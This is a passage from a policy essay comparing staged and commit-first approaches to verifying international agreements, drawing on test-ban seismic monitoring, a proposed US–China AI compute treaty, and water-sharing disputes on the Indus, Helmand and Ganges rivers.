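Governments can test an instrument without a treaty, but they usually need one before they can install it in another country. People who favour a staged approach conclude that governments don't have to make a single choice between verifying first and committing first. Scientists can design and test methods while their governments are still arguing about a limit or refusing to discuss one. Permanent monitoring stations and the inspectors' right of entry can come after the treaty is signed.

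### From technical talks to a tighter limit

Two states that share a river could start by having their engineers meet to discuss gauges, not quotas, so that neither government concedes anything by sending them. The engineers would test their gauges side by side for a season to learn how far the readings differ. The governments would then exchange readings regularly to establish a baseline of what each normally takes. After that, they would sign a loose limit, perhaps slightly above what each already takes, and lower it as the gauges improve.

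A loose limit can hold even when measurement is poor, because a party gains little by breaking it. Suppose a strict quota would let a cheat gain three times what it later loses per period. At the discount rate that Downs and colleagues use, the threat of permanent retaliation would protect that quota if detection took five periods, but not if it took ten. A looser quota, where the gain only equals the loss per period, would hold with either delay. The parties could therefore start with the looser quota and adopt the strict one once they had faster instruments.

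### Twenty years of seismologists in Geneva

The best-documented example of early technical work comes from nuclear testing. In July 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect underground tests. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes a British proposal for about 170 land stations, which were never built. They would have identified 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the rest. Soviet experts expected about 20 such cases a year, and American experts about 100.

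Experts continued to meet occasionally until 1973, when two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that such meetings would achieve nothing and that a standing group needed clear instructions from governments. On 22 July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference set up such a group, called the Group of Scientific Experts, to specify a world network of seismic stations, the links between them and the centres that would process their data. The United States, the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan all sent people to its early sessions, which did not commit them to any limit on testing.

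At first, analysts read the seismograms by eye and sent the results by telex. The Group's first global trial ran from 15 October to 15 December 1984, according to North and Basham's *Canadian Contributions to the Group of Seismic Experts (GSE)* (1985). Stations reported only a few figures for each signal, such as arrival time and strength, mostly over the network that carries the world's weather data. In this trial and the next, the results were analysed at up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. The Conference on Disarmament records that the Group adopted its report on the trial by consensus. Experts from rival blocs could therefore at least agree on what they had learned.

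In 1987 the Group decided to try exchanging complete waveforms as well, which take up far more data but let analysts examine a doubtful event closely. That trial ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991 and, by the account of the Conference on Disarmament, involved 34 countries and 60 stations. Satellite links now carried about three megabytes a day. The Group afterwards gave up the arrangement with several data centres and designed its next trial around one. It had also learned to plan how it would evaluate a system before building it, according to Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*. (Ringdal was the Group's scientific secretary and Console was a member, so both are describing their own work.)

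The third trial began full operation on 1 January 1995, when governments were already negotiating a complete test ban. The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) lists 43 primary stations, 90 auxiliary stations and 60 participating countries in the trial. The single centre ran for a year and a half with only minor interruptions and could process the amount of seismic data expected under the treaty. Its estimates of the depth and size of events still needed work. The Group also wanted procedures to authenticate the data, because a host country might otherwise alter readings before sending them.

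Ringdal reports that the network performed as well as theory predicted in regions with enough stations. Elsewhere the Group had to rely partly on models. It wanted to locate events to within 1,000 square kilometres, roughly a circle 18 kilometres in radius. Achieving that on every continent would take much more calibration.

### What existed when the treaty opened for signature

The negotiators' mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, told them to take the Group's work into account. In late 1995 they asked the Group for technical material to help them choose the treaty's auxiliary stations, as Mykkeltveit and Kradolfer (1995) relate. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. A month earlier, 32 of the 50 primary seismic stations in its plan and 38 of the 120 auxiliary ones were taking part in the trial. That is 70 out of 170, or about 41 per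 cent. (The total happens to match the number of stations in the 1958 proposal.)

The auxiliary stations in the trial were concentrated in North America, Europe and Australia, where suitable equipment already existed. Coverage was thinner in places with poor communications. This gap would have most helped a government that controlled territory in one of those places and wanted to hide a small test there, though other states could still watch with their national technical means. The treaty's planned networks for detecting radioactivity, underwater sound and low-frequency sound in the air were less developed than the seismic one.

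On 1 October 1996, operators around the world changed the trial network to match the treaty's network as far as they could (Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug, 1996). The experimental centre kept running until February 2000, when a permanent centre in Vienna took over. Console recalls that many of the Group's members went on to work for the treaty organisation. More than 300 stations of all four types now operate, according to *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a page by NORSAR, the institute that serves as Norway's data centre for the treaty.

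The treaty is still not in force, because some of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Most of the stations were set up after signature without waiting for it to take effect, but on-site inspections cannot begin until it does. NORSAR claims that no nuclear test could escape the network. That seems too strong for very small explosions in cavities that muffle the signal, a problem seismologists had already described in 1969.

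This history strongly supports part of the staged view. Rival governments let their scientists design and test a system for years without agreeing to anything, and the treaty then used the design. But before negotiations began, the Group had run only two global trials, each lasting about two months or less. Ringdal says the third trial encouraged countries to install good equipment, yet finding participants took much longer than expected and often required money and technical help from other countries. The prospect of a treaty may have contributed as much to the new stations as the trial did.

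The treaty is also a complete ban, so analysts do not have to measure a test's yield. The 1974 ceiling on yields did require this, which is why the American and Soviet governments compared methods at joint explosions in 1988. Agreements that share out water or computing would need this more demanding kind of measurement.

### A staged plan for AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sketches six stages by which the United States and China might reach the kind of halt that MIRI, the researchers' employer, wants. The researchers present these stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation.

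In stage one, the two leaders would issue a joint declaration ruling out certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. Their governments would begin tracking chips, publish limited figures and start research on verification.

In stage two, the governments would set up secure lines between senior officials and make yearly confidential disclosures about the most consequential AI systems. The disclosures would cover what each system can do, the hardware it runs on, and the location and capacity of data centres, but would not include the models themselves. Each government would also give notice before training runs above an agreed size, and other countries could begin making voluntary disclosures.

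In stage three, the two governments would negotiate the limits: a ban on the largest training runs, the transfer of chips to monitored sites, monitoring of chip production, and restrictions on research. They would also test ways to check how chips are used. In stage four, the whole agreement would take effect, including its ceiling of 10²⁴ operations for a training run. The time gained would be used in stage five to work on AI safety and prepare society for more capable systems, and the solutions would be put into practice in stage six.

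This plan expands the checks in stages but imposes the main ceiling all at once, after the parties have tested the methods. It has no early, loose limit that tightens over time, so it is closer to verification first than the word "stages" suggests. It also gives no dates and no test for deciding when a stage is complete. The same omission let Washington and Moscow argue over when Baruch's controls would be good enough.

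In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, urged steps that need no treaty at all. (Scher is also one of the authors, so the two proposals are not independent.) Their suggestions for research include:

- testing the privacy features already built into some AI chips against very skilled attackers;
- building devices that record a short code for the data crossing a network, so that a party can later prove what the data were without having revealed them at the time;
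- planning a neutral data centre where rivals could run sensitive checks without either seeing the other's secrets;
- finding reliable ways to inspect and monitor the hardware in data centres.

The group also wants open projects to develop verification tools, with prizes for people who find flaws. A government acting alone could train its own experts and keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors could later visit the data centres without seeing the equipment. Governments could also work together to track chips and the machines that make them, let academics from different countries discuss verification, and share what they learn with trusted partners.

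Harack and colleagues judge that nobody can yet verify rules on data centre computations, but that five years of serious effort would probably make this possible. Some of the network devices might take only months to design, build and install. These estimates come from a design exercise, and no rival governments have yet tested the devices in anything like the seismologists' trials.

### Stages that stop halfway

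An early stage can last much longer than its supporters intended. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. It exempted underground tests partly because governments thought seismologists could not monitor them well enough. By the late 1960s, monitoring methods had reached the standard governments wanted in 1963. But the next limit, in 1974, still allowed large tests, and the complete ban came only in 1996. In the three decades after 1963, governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

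A partial limit can also weaken the pressure for a stricter one. Schmalberger credits public pressure with bringing the nuclear powers to negotiate, and some of that pressure may have faded once most tests stopped producing fallout. Supporters of stages can reply that by 1963 negotiators had tried for five years to agree on a complete ban and failed, so the realistic alternative may have been no treaty. Still, better instruments did not tighten the limit by themselves. Parties to a staged agreement could guard against this by writing the next step into the first agreement, for example with a ceiling that drops on a fixed date unless they all vote to leave it unchanged.

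A loose limit can also encourage growth. Officials who want more of a resource can treat the ceiling as a target, and a ceiling well above current use, like SALT II's, leaves them room to expand. Such a ceiling may still be better than none if use would otherwise have grown faster, but that is hard to establish.

Even a fixed limit on computing becomes looser over time, because developers learn to build more capable AI with the same number of operations. If efficiency doubled each year, then after three years a training run at the limit would achieve what had initially required a run eight times larger. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research on more efficient methods and lets the agreement's technical body change the limit unless the governing council vetoes the change. This makes the limit easier to tighten than under a treaty that requires new negotiations for every change,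 though the United States and China would control the council.

Technical talks can also take the place of decisions. American, British and Soviet negotiators suspended their test-ban talks in 1980 with no date for resuming them. The Group kept meeting while the nuclear powers continued testing. In 1991, Schmalberger noted that the Geneva conference still had not negotiated a test ban, though the subject had headed its agenda for more than ten years. A government that wanted to go on testing could easily send a seismologist to Geneva and say that it was dealing with the issue.

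Defenders of the Group think it did more good than harm. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) argues that it helped keep the idea of a complete ban alive when governments had little interest in one. Once governments began negotiating in earnest in 1994, they finished in less than three years, and they did not have to start by arguing over how a seismic network should work. Nobody can say how long they would have taken without the Group. The Group seems unlikely to have delayed the treaty by much, since the nuclear powers had military reasons to continue testing regardless of its work.

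The Group, however, had twenty years to prepare, and experts on AI verification may have less time. Delay could make both chips and researchers harder to track. Scher and colleagues expect AI hardware to spread and its supply chain to become less concentrated. If preparations took as long as they did for the test ban, inspectors might have well-tested methods but no reliable way to find the chips.

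## Whether a signed quota brings the gauges it needs, in Pakistan and on the Helmand

Afghanistan and Iran signed the Helmand treaty in 1973, and Pakistan's four provinces signed the Water Apportionment Accord in 1991. Both agreements set river quotas before there were gauges that all the parties trusted. If monitoring tends to follow commitment, as people who favour committing first expect, both should have such gauges by now, 53 years after the treaty and 35 years after the accord.

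### The quotas of 1991

The Accord binds the provinces of one country, so it is not a treaty. But a federation has several things that rival states lack: a national budget, a regulator, a council where provinces can take complaints, and engineers who can visit any barrage without a visa. No province has to worry that a river gauge will expose its military secrets. Gauges should therefore be easier to install in Pakistan than between states, and if they were slow to come even there, a signature alone probably won't produce them between rivals. (One difference works the other way. A province can wait for the federal government to pay for gauges, while a state usually has to find the money itself.)

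The annual shares, as given by Anwar and Bhatti, in *Pakistan’s Water Apportionment Accord of 1991*, are as follows.

| Province | Billion cubic metres a year | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punjab | 69.0 | 48.9% |
| Sindh | 60.1 | 42.6% |
| Khyber Pakhtunkhwa | 7.1 | 5.1% |
| Balochistan | 4.8 | 3.4% |

Another 3.7 billion cubic metres go to small community-run canals in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, which the Accord lists as ungauged. That brings the total to 144.7 billion.

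The quotas were easy to sign because they promised more water than the provinces were taking. Leghari (2026), in *Water Apportionment Accord-1991*, puts the total at 114.35 million acre-feet, excluding the community canals, compared with actual use of about 102 to 104 million. The negotiators expected new reservoirs to supply the rest. Punjab's quota was close to what it already used, while Balochistan's was more than double its use. The accord resembles the undemanding treaties that Downs and colleagues describe, except that the extra water depended on unbuilt dams. In most years the provinces have had to share a shortage in the sowing months, and the quotas have become much harder to keep.

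In 1992 Parliament created the Indus River System Authority (Irsa), with members from each province and the federal government, to carry out the Accord. Irsa forecasts how much water the coming season will bring and works out each province's allocation. The provinces then submit orders, called indents, and Irsa directs reservoir releases to meet them. Its members usually decide unanimously, but a majority is enough. Anwar and Bhatti note that Irsa does not publish its flow estimates.

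At the barrages, staff read the water level by hand and look up the flow in a rating table. If silt has raised the river bed since engineers drew up the table, staff can report the level honestly and still get the flow wrong. When the provinces signed, they had hand-read gauges and past records of use, but neither Sindh nor Punjab would accept the other's measurements.

### How a river loses water on paper

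The 16,000 cusecs that Sindh's politicians could not account for in May 2022 came from a subtraction. Engineers add the flow leaving Taunsa, on the Indus, to the flow leaving Panjnad, on the tributary that joins the Indus further down. They take away the recorded withdrawals along the way and the flow that arrives at Guddu:

loss = Taunsa + Panjnad − recorded withdrawals − Guddu

Suppose the upper two gauges read 80,000 cusecs together, nobody records a withdrawal, and Guddu reads 64,000. The formula gives a loss of 16,000 cusecs, or 20 per cent, whatever the cause. All of it may have seeped into the ground or evaporated. Perhaps only 6,000 did, and farmers with pumps and illegal outlets took the other 10,000. Or 74,000 cusecs may have left the upper barrages and 70,000 reached Guddu, so that the river lost only 4,000 and gauge errors of 8 or 9 per cent account for the rest.

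Timing adds another error. If the river is rising by 5,000 cusecs a day and the water takes four days to reach Guddu, a comparison of same-day readings will show a loss of 20,000 cusecs that never happened. When the river is falling, the same comparison will show a false gain.

In January 2022 the reported water loss between Taunsa and Panjnad upstream and Guddu downstream averaged 35 per cent, with daily values from 6 to 63 per cent. The river bed is unlikely to have absorbed ten times as large a share of the flow on one day as on another, so timing, gauge errors or changing withdrawals probably explain much of the variation. Averaging over the month removes most of the timing error, provided the river is about as high at the end as at the beginning. It does not remove consistent gauge bias, so the 35 per cent average could still reflect theft, seepage or bad calibration.

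Sindh blames theft. According to Dawn, Khuhro used that word in May 2022 for the missing 16,000 cusecs and complained that two link canals were illegally carrying another 20,000. He also said that 79,000 cusecs were flowing from Taunsa when there should have been 100,000, a shortfall of 21,000. He seems to have combined two separate complaints. Water that a link canal takes at or above Taunsa would explain why too little leaves the barrage, but not why water disappears further downstream.

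Punjab's representatives blame a lack of storage. In Dawn's *Call for proper water measurement to ensure efficient distribution* (2021), Punjab's member of Irsa tells a parliamentary committee that the shares are based on 114 million acre-feet when only 102 million are available, and that about 22 million run unused into the sea. The committee also heard that Sindh reports higher losses than Punjab, although its canal system is 600 miles long and Punjab's is 2,600. The difference was attributed to Sindh's flat, sandy land and hot climate. That explanation is physically reasonable, but someone in Punjab could still suspect Sindh of inflating its losses, just as people in Sindh suspect Punjab of hiding its withdrawals. The committee heard that no reliable system existed to test either suspicion.

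Punjab's own reports have added to the suspicion. Between 1977 and 1982, Punjab used an average of 67.3 billion cubic metres a year. Anwar and Bhatti's figures show that it has not reported using that much in any year since the Accord, and that its reported use from 1993 to 2014 averaged 8.7 per cent less. From 2010 to 2017, the years for which figures are easily available, Irsa's allocations to Punjab were only about 3.6 per cent below the old average, so smaller allocations do not seem to explain the whole drop.

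A province has a reason to report high use while it bargains for a quota, and low use once it has one. The figures fit that pattern but do not prove it. Punjab says silt has reduced the reservoirs' capacity, and the two periods compared only partly overlap.

### Two attempts at telemetry

Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's military ruler, ordered the first telemetry system in 2000, nine years after the Accord. The Water and Power Development Authority (Wapda), which runs the country's large dams, had it installed in 2002–03 at 23 sites, including Guddu and Sukkur, for 350 million rupees. Hussain reports in *Pakistan okays PKR 23.83B telemetry system to track provincial water distribution* that the sensors were poorly calibrated and their readings differed from the manual ones, which made the provinces trust each other less.

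Accounts differ even on when the system failed. Hussain writes that it had collapsed by 2007 and that some of the equipment went for scrap. Wapda told Dawn that the system had worked for more than a decade and blamed Irsa for never taking it over (*Telemetry 2.0*, 2025). Irsa's director of operations answered that most of the people running it were Wapda staff. He also pointed to mismatched data from Tarbela, Mangla and Chashma, where Wapda ran the monitoring. A 2015 evaluation found the system obsolete, and the government later shelved a 2016 plan to try again at seven sites.

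By then the obstacle was no longer mainly technical. Bhatti, Anwar and Ali Shah (2019), in *Revisiting telemetry in Pakistan’s Indus Basin Irrigation System*, installed instruments on canals and found that they could measure flows frequently and display them remotely with little delay or data loss. They recommended that the government pay a contractor for good data rather than buy equipment. Under such a contract, a supplier whose sensors drifted would presumably lose money, whereas no particular party did when the first system failed.

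The government bought equipment again. The federal planning ministry's working party approved the present project in February 2024. It covers 27 sites and costs 23.83 billion rupees, or about 882 million per site, compared with a 2018 estimate of 343 million. Wapda is again in charge, with the same consultants. By July 2025 engineers had set up trial installations at Kotri, the last barrage before the sea, and at Marala on the Chenab, and Irsa was checking whether the old rating tables agreed with the new sensors. Dawn gives both 2026 and 2027 as the completion date. If the system is completed in 2027, that will be 36 years after the Accord. Irsa will take it over two years after completion, and the contractor must fix any defects in the meantime.

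The two barrages not yet handed over to the installers in July 2025 were Guddu and Sukkur, both in Sindh. Sindh has complained more loudly than anyone about missing telemetry, so this seems to count against the view that only Punjab has a reason to delay. But the delay may be due to construction. Both barrages are being rebuilt, and some of the new sensors sit on the gates, so it would make little sense to install them before the old gates are replaced. Dawn's *WB team inspects work on Guddu Barrage rehabilitation* (2025) gives March 2027 as the target for Guddu, and Dawn's *Progressing steadily with Sukkur barrage* gives June 2027 for Sukkur. The Express Tribune's *44 of 66 Sukkur Barrage gates replaced* (2026) reports that workers had replaced 44 gates at Sukkur by June 2026.

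But Sindh is also upstream of Balochistan, which receives its Indus water through the Guddu and Sukkur barrages. In the summer of 2026, Balochistan accused Sindh of failing to release Balochistan's share, according to Dawn's *Interprovincial water discord and Irsa*. Precise gauges at the two barrages would help Sindh in its dispute with Punjab but might hurt it in the one with Balochistan. The building work is probably enough to explain the delay, though Sindh could also use it as an excuse.

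It is unclear how many of the 27 sites were working by late 2026. In May, ARY News' *Govt speeds up work to add 8 MAF water storage* (2026) reported an official claim that Wapda had expanded its telemetry to follow river flows in real time, but the claim named no barrages. In October, Ali's *Pakistan needs smarter water management* (2026) still argued that the country needed better measurement and allocation more than it needed storage.

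Telemetry at the barrages will also miss tampering at individual canal outlets. In the autumn of 2026, with winter supplies 22 per cent short, Punjab's irrigation department inspected 19,436 outlets and found that people had tampered with 1,311 of them, according to UA.News' *In Punjab, 63 people detained during campaign against illegal water extraction*. Sensors at 27 sites could show that a province took too much water, but they could not identify which farmers took it.

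### Disputes that do not depend on gauges

Some of the provinces' disagreements would remain even if measurement were perfect. The Accord never defines a shortage. Sindh thinks every province should lose the same proportion of its quota when water is short. Punjab thinks the provinces should go back to the proportions of 1977–82, when it used 53 per cent of the water. Since 2003 Irsa has followed a compromise called the three-tier formula, which uses the old proportions in the driest years and exempts the two smaller provinces from shortages. Anwar and Bhatti find that the Accord's appendices support Sindh's reading.

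In a year with 120 billion cubic metres to share, leaving aside the community canals, Sindh would receive 42.6 per cent, or about 51.2 billion, under its own reading. One reading of the exemption implies that the two smaller provinces receive their full quotas. If Punjab and Sindh then divided the rest in the old proportions, Sindh would receive about 48 billion. It would lose roughly 6 per cent of its water because of how the rule is read, about as much as it might lose to an ordinary gauge error without anyone noticing.

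In a 2026 dispute of this kind, Irsa cut Sindh's supply because Sindh had received too much water in April. Sindh did not deny receiving the water, but argued that the surplus came from rain and did not count against its quota.

### A treaty that depends on one Afghan station

The Helmand rises in the Afghan mountains and runs about 1,150 kilometres to the wetlands on the Iranian border. After Iran rejected a British arbitration award in 1905, a joint commission measured water levels for about three decades and agreed on Iran's share in droughts, according to *The Long Winding River* (Mayar 2023), a report for the Afghanistan Analysts Network. Three neutral experts then studied the basin and in 1951 recommended that Iran receive 22 cubic metres per second. In the treaty of 13 March 1973, Afghanistan added four more as a gesture of goodwill. The quota was therefore based on earlier measurement,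 and the agreement lacked only a way to check it afterwards.

The total of 26 cubic metres per second, or about 820 million cubic metres a year, is an average for a normal year. The monthly shares run from 2.32 cubic metres per second in September to 78.16 in February. The treaty defines a normal year as one in which 5,661.7 million cubic metres pass the gauging station at Dehrawud, in Afghanistan, between October and the following September. That is an average of about 180 cubic metres per second, so Iran is owed roughly one seventh of the flow there. In a drought its share falls in proportion:

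share owed = normal share × (actual flow at Dehrawud ÷ normal flow at Dehrawud)

If the river carries 60 per cent of its normal flow, Iran is owed 15.6 cubic metres per second instead of 26. Iran's share may often be reduced. *The Helmand River and the Afghan-Iranian Treaty of 1973* (Hearns, 2015) gives the river's average discharge as about 140 cubic metres per second and describes it as highly variable. If that figure holds for Dehrawud, the average year is well below "normal", and Iran is owed about 20 cubic metres per second.

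Checking the treaty takes two measurements. The flow at Dehrawud determines how much Iran is owed, and the flow at the border shows how much it got. Between the two lies the Kajaki reservoir, where Afghanistan can hold water back. The treaty gives Iran the right to receive Dehrawud's monthly data on request and to send its commissioner to observe and measure there. At the border, the two governments agreed to fix the places of delivery within three months of the treaty taking effect and to build joint measuring structures. They never built them. Each side now measures on its own territory, and Afghan records generally show more water delivered than Iranian records show received. (On the Ganges, by contrast, India and Bangladesh gauge the flow together.)

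Satellite images do little to show whether Iran is getting its share of the water. Under the treaty, that share depends only on the flow at Dehrawud, where Iran has no instrument, and not on the level of the Kajaki reservoir. When images from the summers of 2022 and 2023 showed water covering most of the reservoir's usual area, Iranian politicians took this as proof that Afghanistan was hoarding, but the images did not show the reservoir's volume.

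Iran had received 417 million cubic metres since the start of the water year, less than half its normal-year entitlement, according to Ariana News' 2026 report *Iran receives 417 million cubic meters of water from Afghanistan this year*. The comparison makes the shortfall look larger than it was, because the year was not over. It also uses 850 million for the entitlement, where Mayar gives 820. The treaty's monthly shares from October to the end of May add up to about 690 million, of which 417 million is 60 per cent. So if the flow at Dehrawud was also 60 per cent of normal, Afghanistan had delivered everything it owed by then. Such a low flow seems unlikely in what the report calls one of Afghanistan's wettest periods in recent years, but without the station's records Iran cannot show that it was cheated.

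### The visits of 2000 and 2023

Technical teams from both countries visited Dehrawud and Kajaki together in July 2000, during a severe drought. According to an Iranian letter to the United Nations, quoted by Mayar, they measured 46.8 cubic metres per second at the Dehrawud station and found a billion cubic metres in the Kajaki reservoir. They concluded that no water was reaching Iran mainly because the Kajaki dam's gates were shut. Iran's share for July in a normal year is 13.72 cubic metres per second, less than a third of what was flowing into the reservoir. A UN consultant who later visited the region also said the Afghan dams were full.

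The joint measurement was good, but it did not restore the flow. Iran complained to the UN in March 2001 and again in December 2002. The end of the drought and the fall of the first Taliban government changed the situation more than the joint finding did.

The station worked only intermittently during the wars that followed. The Diplomat's *Afghanistan’s Kamal Khan Dam and the Helmand River Treaty* dates its destruction to 2021, the year the Taliban returned to power. The station reportedly started working again in March 2023. That May, Iran's president publicly warned Afghanistan's rulers to release the water, and about a week later border guards exchanged fire. Iran reported three deaths. Many analysts linked the shooting to the river, though officials on both sides played down the connection.

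In August 2023 the Taliban let Iranian experts measure the flow at Dehrawud with their Afghan colleagues, but did not let them visit Kajaki. The teams measured seven cubic metres per second, about 90 per cent below normal. If the shares scale month by month, Iran's August share fell from 9.37 cubic metres per second to less than one. Iran's energy minister called the decline unnerving and asked only for a proportionally smaller share. Iran had reduced its demand within days of an agreed reading, against its own interest. This is the best evidence in either case that joint measurement can narrow a dispute.

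Iran then asked for monthly inspections. Mayar thought the Taliban were unlikely to agree because Iran did not recognise their government. The treaty already gave Iran the right to measure at Dehrawud, but whoever held the station could still ask for something in return for access.

In August 2026 the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman described the water right as a fixed subject of every negotiation with Afghanistan, according to Sputnik Afghanistan's *بقائی* (2026). The two countries' foreign ministers discussed it again in Tehran on 2 December, along with joint water management. Trend's *Iran, Afghanistan discuss border security, water rights and economic ties* mentions no decision on gauges.

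### Which side resists measurement

Each side blames the other for the lack of joint gauging stations. The Diplomat's article, which defends the Afghan position, claims that Iran has always opposed joint stations at the border because it was receiving more than its share in normal and wet years. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published an estimate that Iran had received 40 per cent more than its entitlement in normal years, which would be about 330 million extra cubic metres a year. Nobody can confirm that estimate, because the stations that would have measured the flow do not exist. Afghan officials also say that Iran has installed pumps near the river bed and that its refusal to remove them has delayed work on the stations.

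Iranian officials say that Afghanistan shuts its gates and keeps Iranian experts out. Some Iranian media suspect the Taliban of holding the water back to gain diplomatic recognition. A remark by the Taliban's water minister in July 2022 gives the Iranian side some support. He called the treaty unworkable and made the missing gauges a reason for not delivering the water, saying that Afghanistan could deliver Iran's share precisely only after modern measuring devices were in place.

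Neither Afghanistan nor Iran has refused the gauges outright. Their water commissioners have met at least 25 times in 20 years and agreed to joint stations in 2019, and the two governments settled on a timetable in August 2022. TOLOnews quotes an Afghan official announcing a similar agreement while the Kamal Khan dam, which opened in 2021, was still unfinished.

Each government seems to most want the gauge that would constrain the other, which makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. Iran has pressed for access to Dehrawud, where a high reading would increase what Afghanistan owes. Afghanistan has argued mostly about the border, where a joint station would count all the water Iran receives, including the floodwater that Iran says should not count.

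### The gain from ambiguity

A party may put off building a gauge it has promised because it would be worse off with one. It benefits from the gauge only if its yearly gain from having fewer disputes would be greater than its yearly share of the gauge's cost plus what it gains each year from the lack of a trusted measurement.

Suppose b is 6 and c is 1 for both parties, and the missing gauge lets one of them take water worth 10 a year from the other. If they built the gauge, the party taking the water would lose 5 a year (6 − 10 − 1) and the other would gain 15 (6 + 10 − 1). Together they would gain 10 a year, but a joint station needs both parties' consent. The party that would gain 15 could pay the other between 5 and 15 a year to agree. But it may well refuse to pay again for a gauge the treaty already entitles it to.

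The party that gains from unmeasured flow can change. For decades after 1973, Afghan governments were too weak to control the river, water ran into Iran unchecked, and Iran had the better reason to leave the border unmeasured. Once Afghanistan could store more of the water, it had more to gain from uncertainty in dry years. Afghan opinion of the treaty has also changed. Nagheeby (2023), in *The Worst or the Best Treaty?*, reports that Afghans once called the man who signed it a traitor and now call him a martyr, and that some describe the treaty as the best in the world. One possible reason is that a ceiling on Iran's share is worth more to a country that can keep the rest.

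None of this proves that anyone delayed a gauge on purpose. A coup removed the Afghan government four months after it signed the treaty, and from 1978 the country was at war for decades. Iran had a revolution and then fought Iraq for eight years. The two countries ratified the treaty during the roughly five fairly quiet years between the coup and the war in Afghanistan and still did not finish the stations, but part of that time had passed before the treaty took effect. In Pakistan, bad calibration and poor maintenance may be enough to explain why the first system failed. The two cases support the weaker conclusion that a party has a reason to let the gauges come late if it gains from ambiguity, and that a signed quota does not remove that reason.

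The signatures did have some effect. Iran could demand access to Dehrawud because the treaty gave it the right, and Pakistan's parliament could tell Irsa to follow the Accord because the Accord existed. But both agreements lacked a rule for the time before the gauges worked. The Helmand treaty could have counted any year as normal unless Afghanistan supplied Dehrawud's data and let Iran check them. This would not have changed what Afghanistan owed in a normal or wet year, when it owes the full share anyway. In a drought, Afghanistan would have asked Iranian engineers to come and read the gauge, because it would have needed their check to deliver less.

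## What joint measurement settles and what it leaves open, on the Ganges, the Rio Grande and the Indus

Unlike Afghanistan and Iran, India and Bangladesh have gauges that engineers from both countries read together. For thirty years a joint committee has sent both governments the same figures for the Ganges. The two countries still argue about whether Bangladesh gets a fair share of the river, and by early December 2026 they had not begun talks on replacing a treaty that was days from expiring.

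### Sharing the river at Farakka

In 1975 India opened the Farakka Barrage, just upstream of Bangladesh, to divert Ganges water into a canal and flush silt from the river that serves Kolkata's port. The two countries shared the dry-season flow under a 1977 agreement and two later arrangements, the last of which lapsed in 1988. An environmental campaigner quoted in Khaleej Times' *Bangladesh presses India for new deal before Ganges water treaty expires* (2026) says at least three rivers in Bangladesh almost dried up in the years without an agreement.

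Bangladesh and India signed their *Treaty on Sharing of the Ganga/Ganges Waters at Farakka* on 12 December 1996, and the first sharing season began 20 days later. They could start that soon because they had flow records for Farakka going back to 1949 and had already shared water by ten-day periods under the 1977 agreement. The treaty established both the quota and the joint teams, but much of the preparation for measuring predated it.

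The treaty covers January to May, which it divides into fifteen periods of about ten days. If 70,000 cusecs or less reach Farakka, each country gets half. Between 70,000 and 75,000, Bangladesh gets 35,000 and India the rest. Above 75,000, India gets 40,000 and Bangladesh the rest. From 11 March to 10 May, the driest part of the season, the two countries instead take turns receiving a guaranteed 35,000 cusecs, for three periods each.

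| Flow at Farakka (cusecs) | India | Bangladesh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60,000, no guarantee in force | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 60,000, Bangladesh's turn | 25,000 | 35,000 |
| 60,000, India's turn | 35,000 | 25,000 |
| 72,000 | 37,000 | 35,000 |
| 90,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |

The formula also determines how an error in measuring the total affects each country's entitlement. If the teams read a flow of 90,000 as 85,500, which is 5 per cent too low, Bangladesh's entitlement falls by 4,500 and India's does not change. At 60,000, with no guarantee in force, the same percentage error lowers each country's entitlement by 1,500.

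The joint teams record daily flows below the barrage, in the canal and at the navigation lock, so they can see how India divides the river as well as how much it releases. They also measure at Hardinge Bridge in Bangladesh. ETV Bharat's *India, Bangladesh Begin Joint Water Measurements As Ganges Treaty Enters Final Year* (2026) reports that India sent two engineers to the bridge and Bangladesh sent four to Farakka at the start of the latest season. The measurements went ahead even though relations had worsened since Bangladesh's former prime minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India in 2024, and the Bangladeshi authorities arranged extra security for the Indian team.

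Seeing the gauges can change what a government claims. After a Bangladeshi delegation visited Farakka in March 2025, its head, Mohammad Abul Hossain, attributed the lower flow to natural causes, according to The Daily Ittefaq. Jago News quotes him as saying that some years bring less water than others. Like Iran's energy minister after the joint reading on the Helmand, he accepted an explanation that did not help his side.

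### The first dry season

H.D. Deve Gowda, the Indian prime minister who signed the treaty, told the Parliament of India (1996) the same day that each country would receive a guaranteed 35,000 cusecs in its turn. In the treaty's own figures, the average flow from 1949 to 1988 is below 70,000 cusecs in all six periods between 11 March and 10 May, so even in an average year the country without the guarantee would get less than 35,000 in each of those periods.

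In the last week of March 1997, only 46,000 cusecs reached Farakka, 29 per cent below the 1949–88 average for those days, according to Himal's *Test of the treaty*. When the flow falls below 50,000 cusecs, the treaty requires the governments to consult immediately and adjust the shares fairly, but does not specify how. India's water minister told parliament that India had started talks as soon as it noted the low flow on 22 March, but that the two sides had been unable to decide anything, Business Standard's *Govt Flayed For Hasty Decision On Farakka* reported that May.

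A better gauge would not have helped, because the shares depended on a rule that the negotiators had not written. The last days of March are one of the periods when India is guaranteed 35,000 cusecs. If India had taken the full amount, Bangladesh would have received 11,000, whereas an equal split would have given each country 23,000. The difference of 12,000 cusecs was about a quarter of the river's flow.

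Nishat and Pasha (2010) looked at the flows released in 1997 and 1998 and concluded that the two countries followed the treaty more effectively in the second year.

### Different verdicts from the same records

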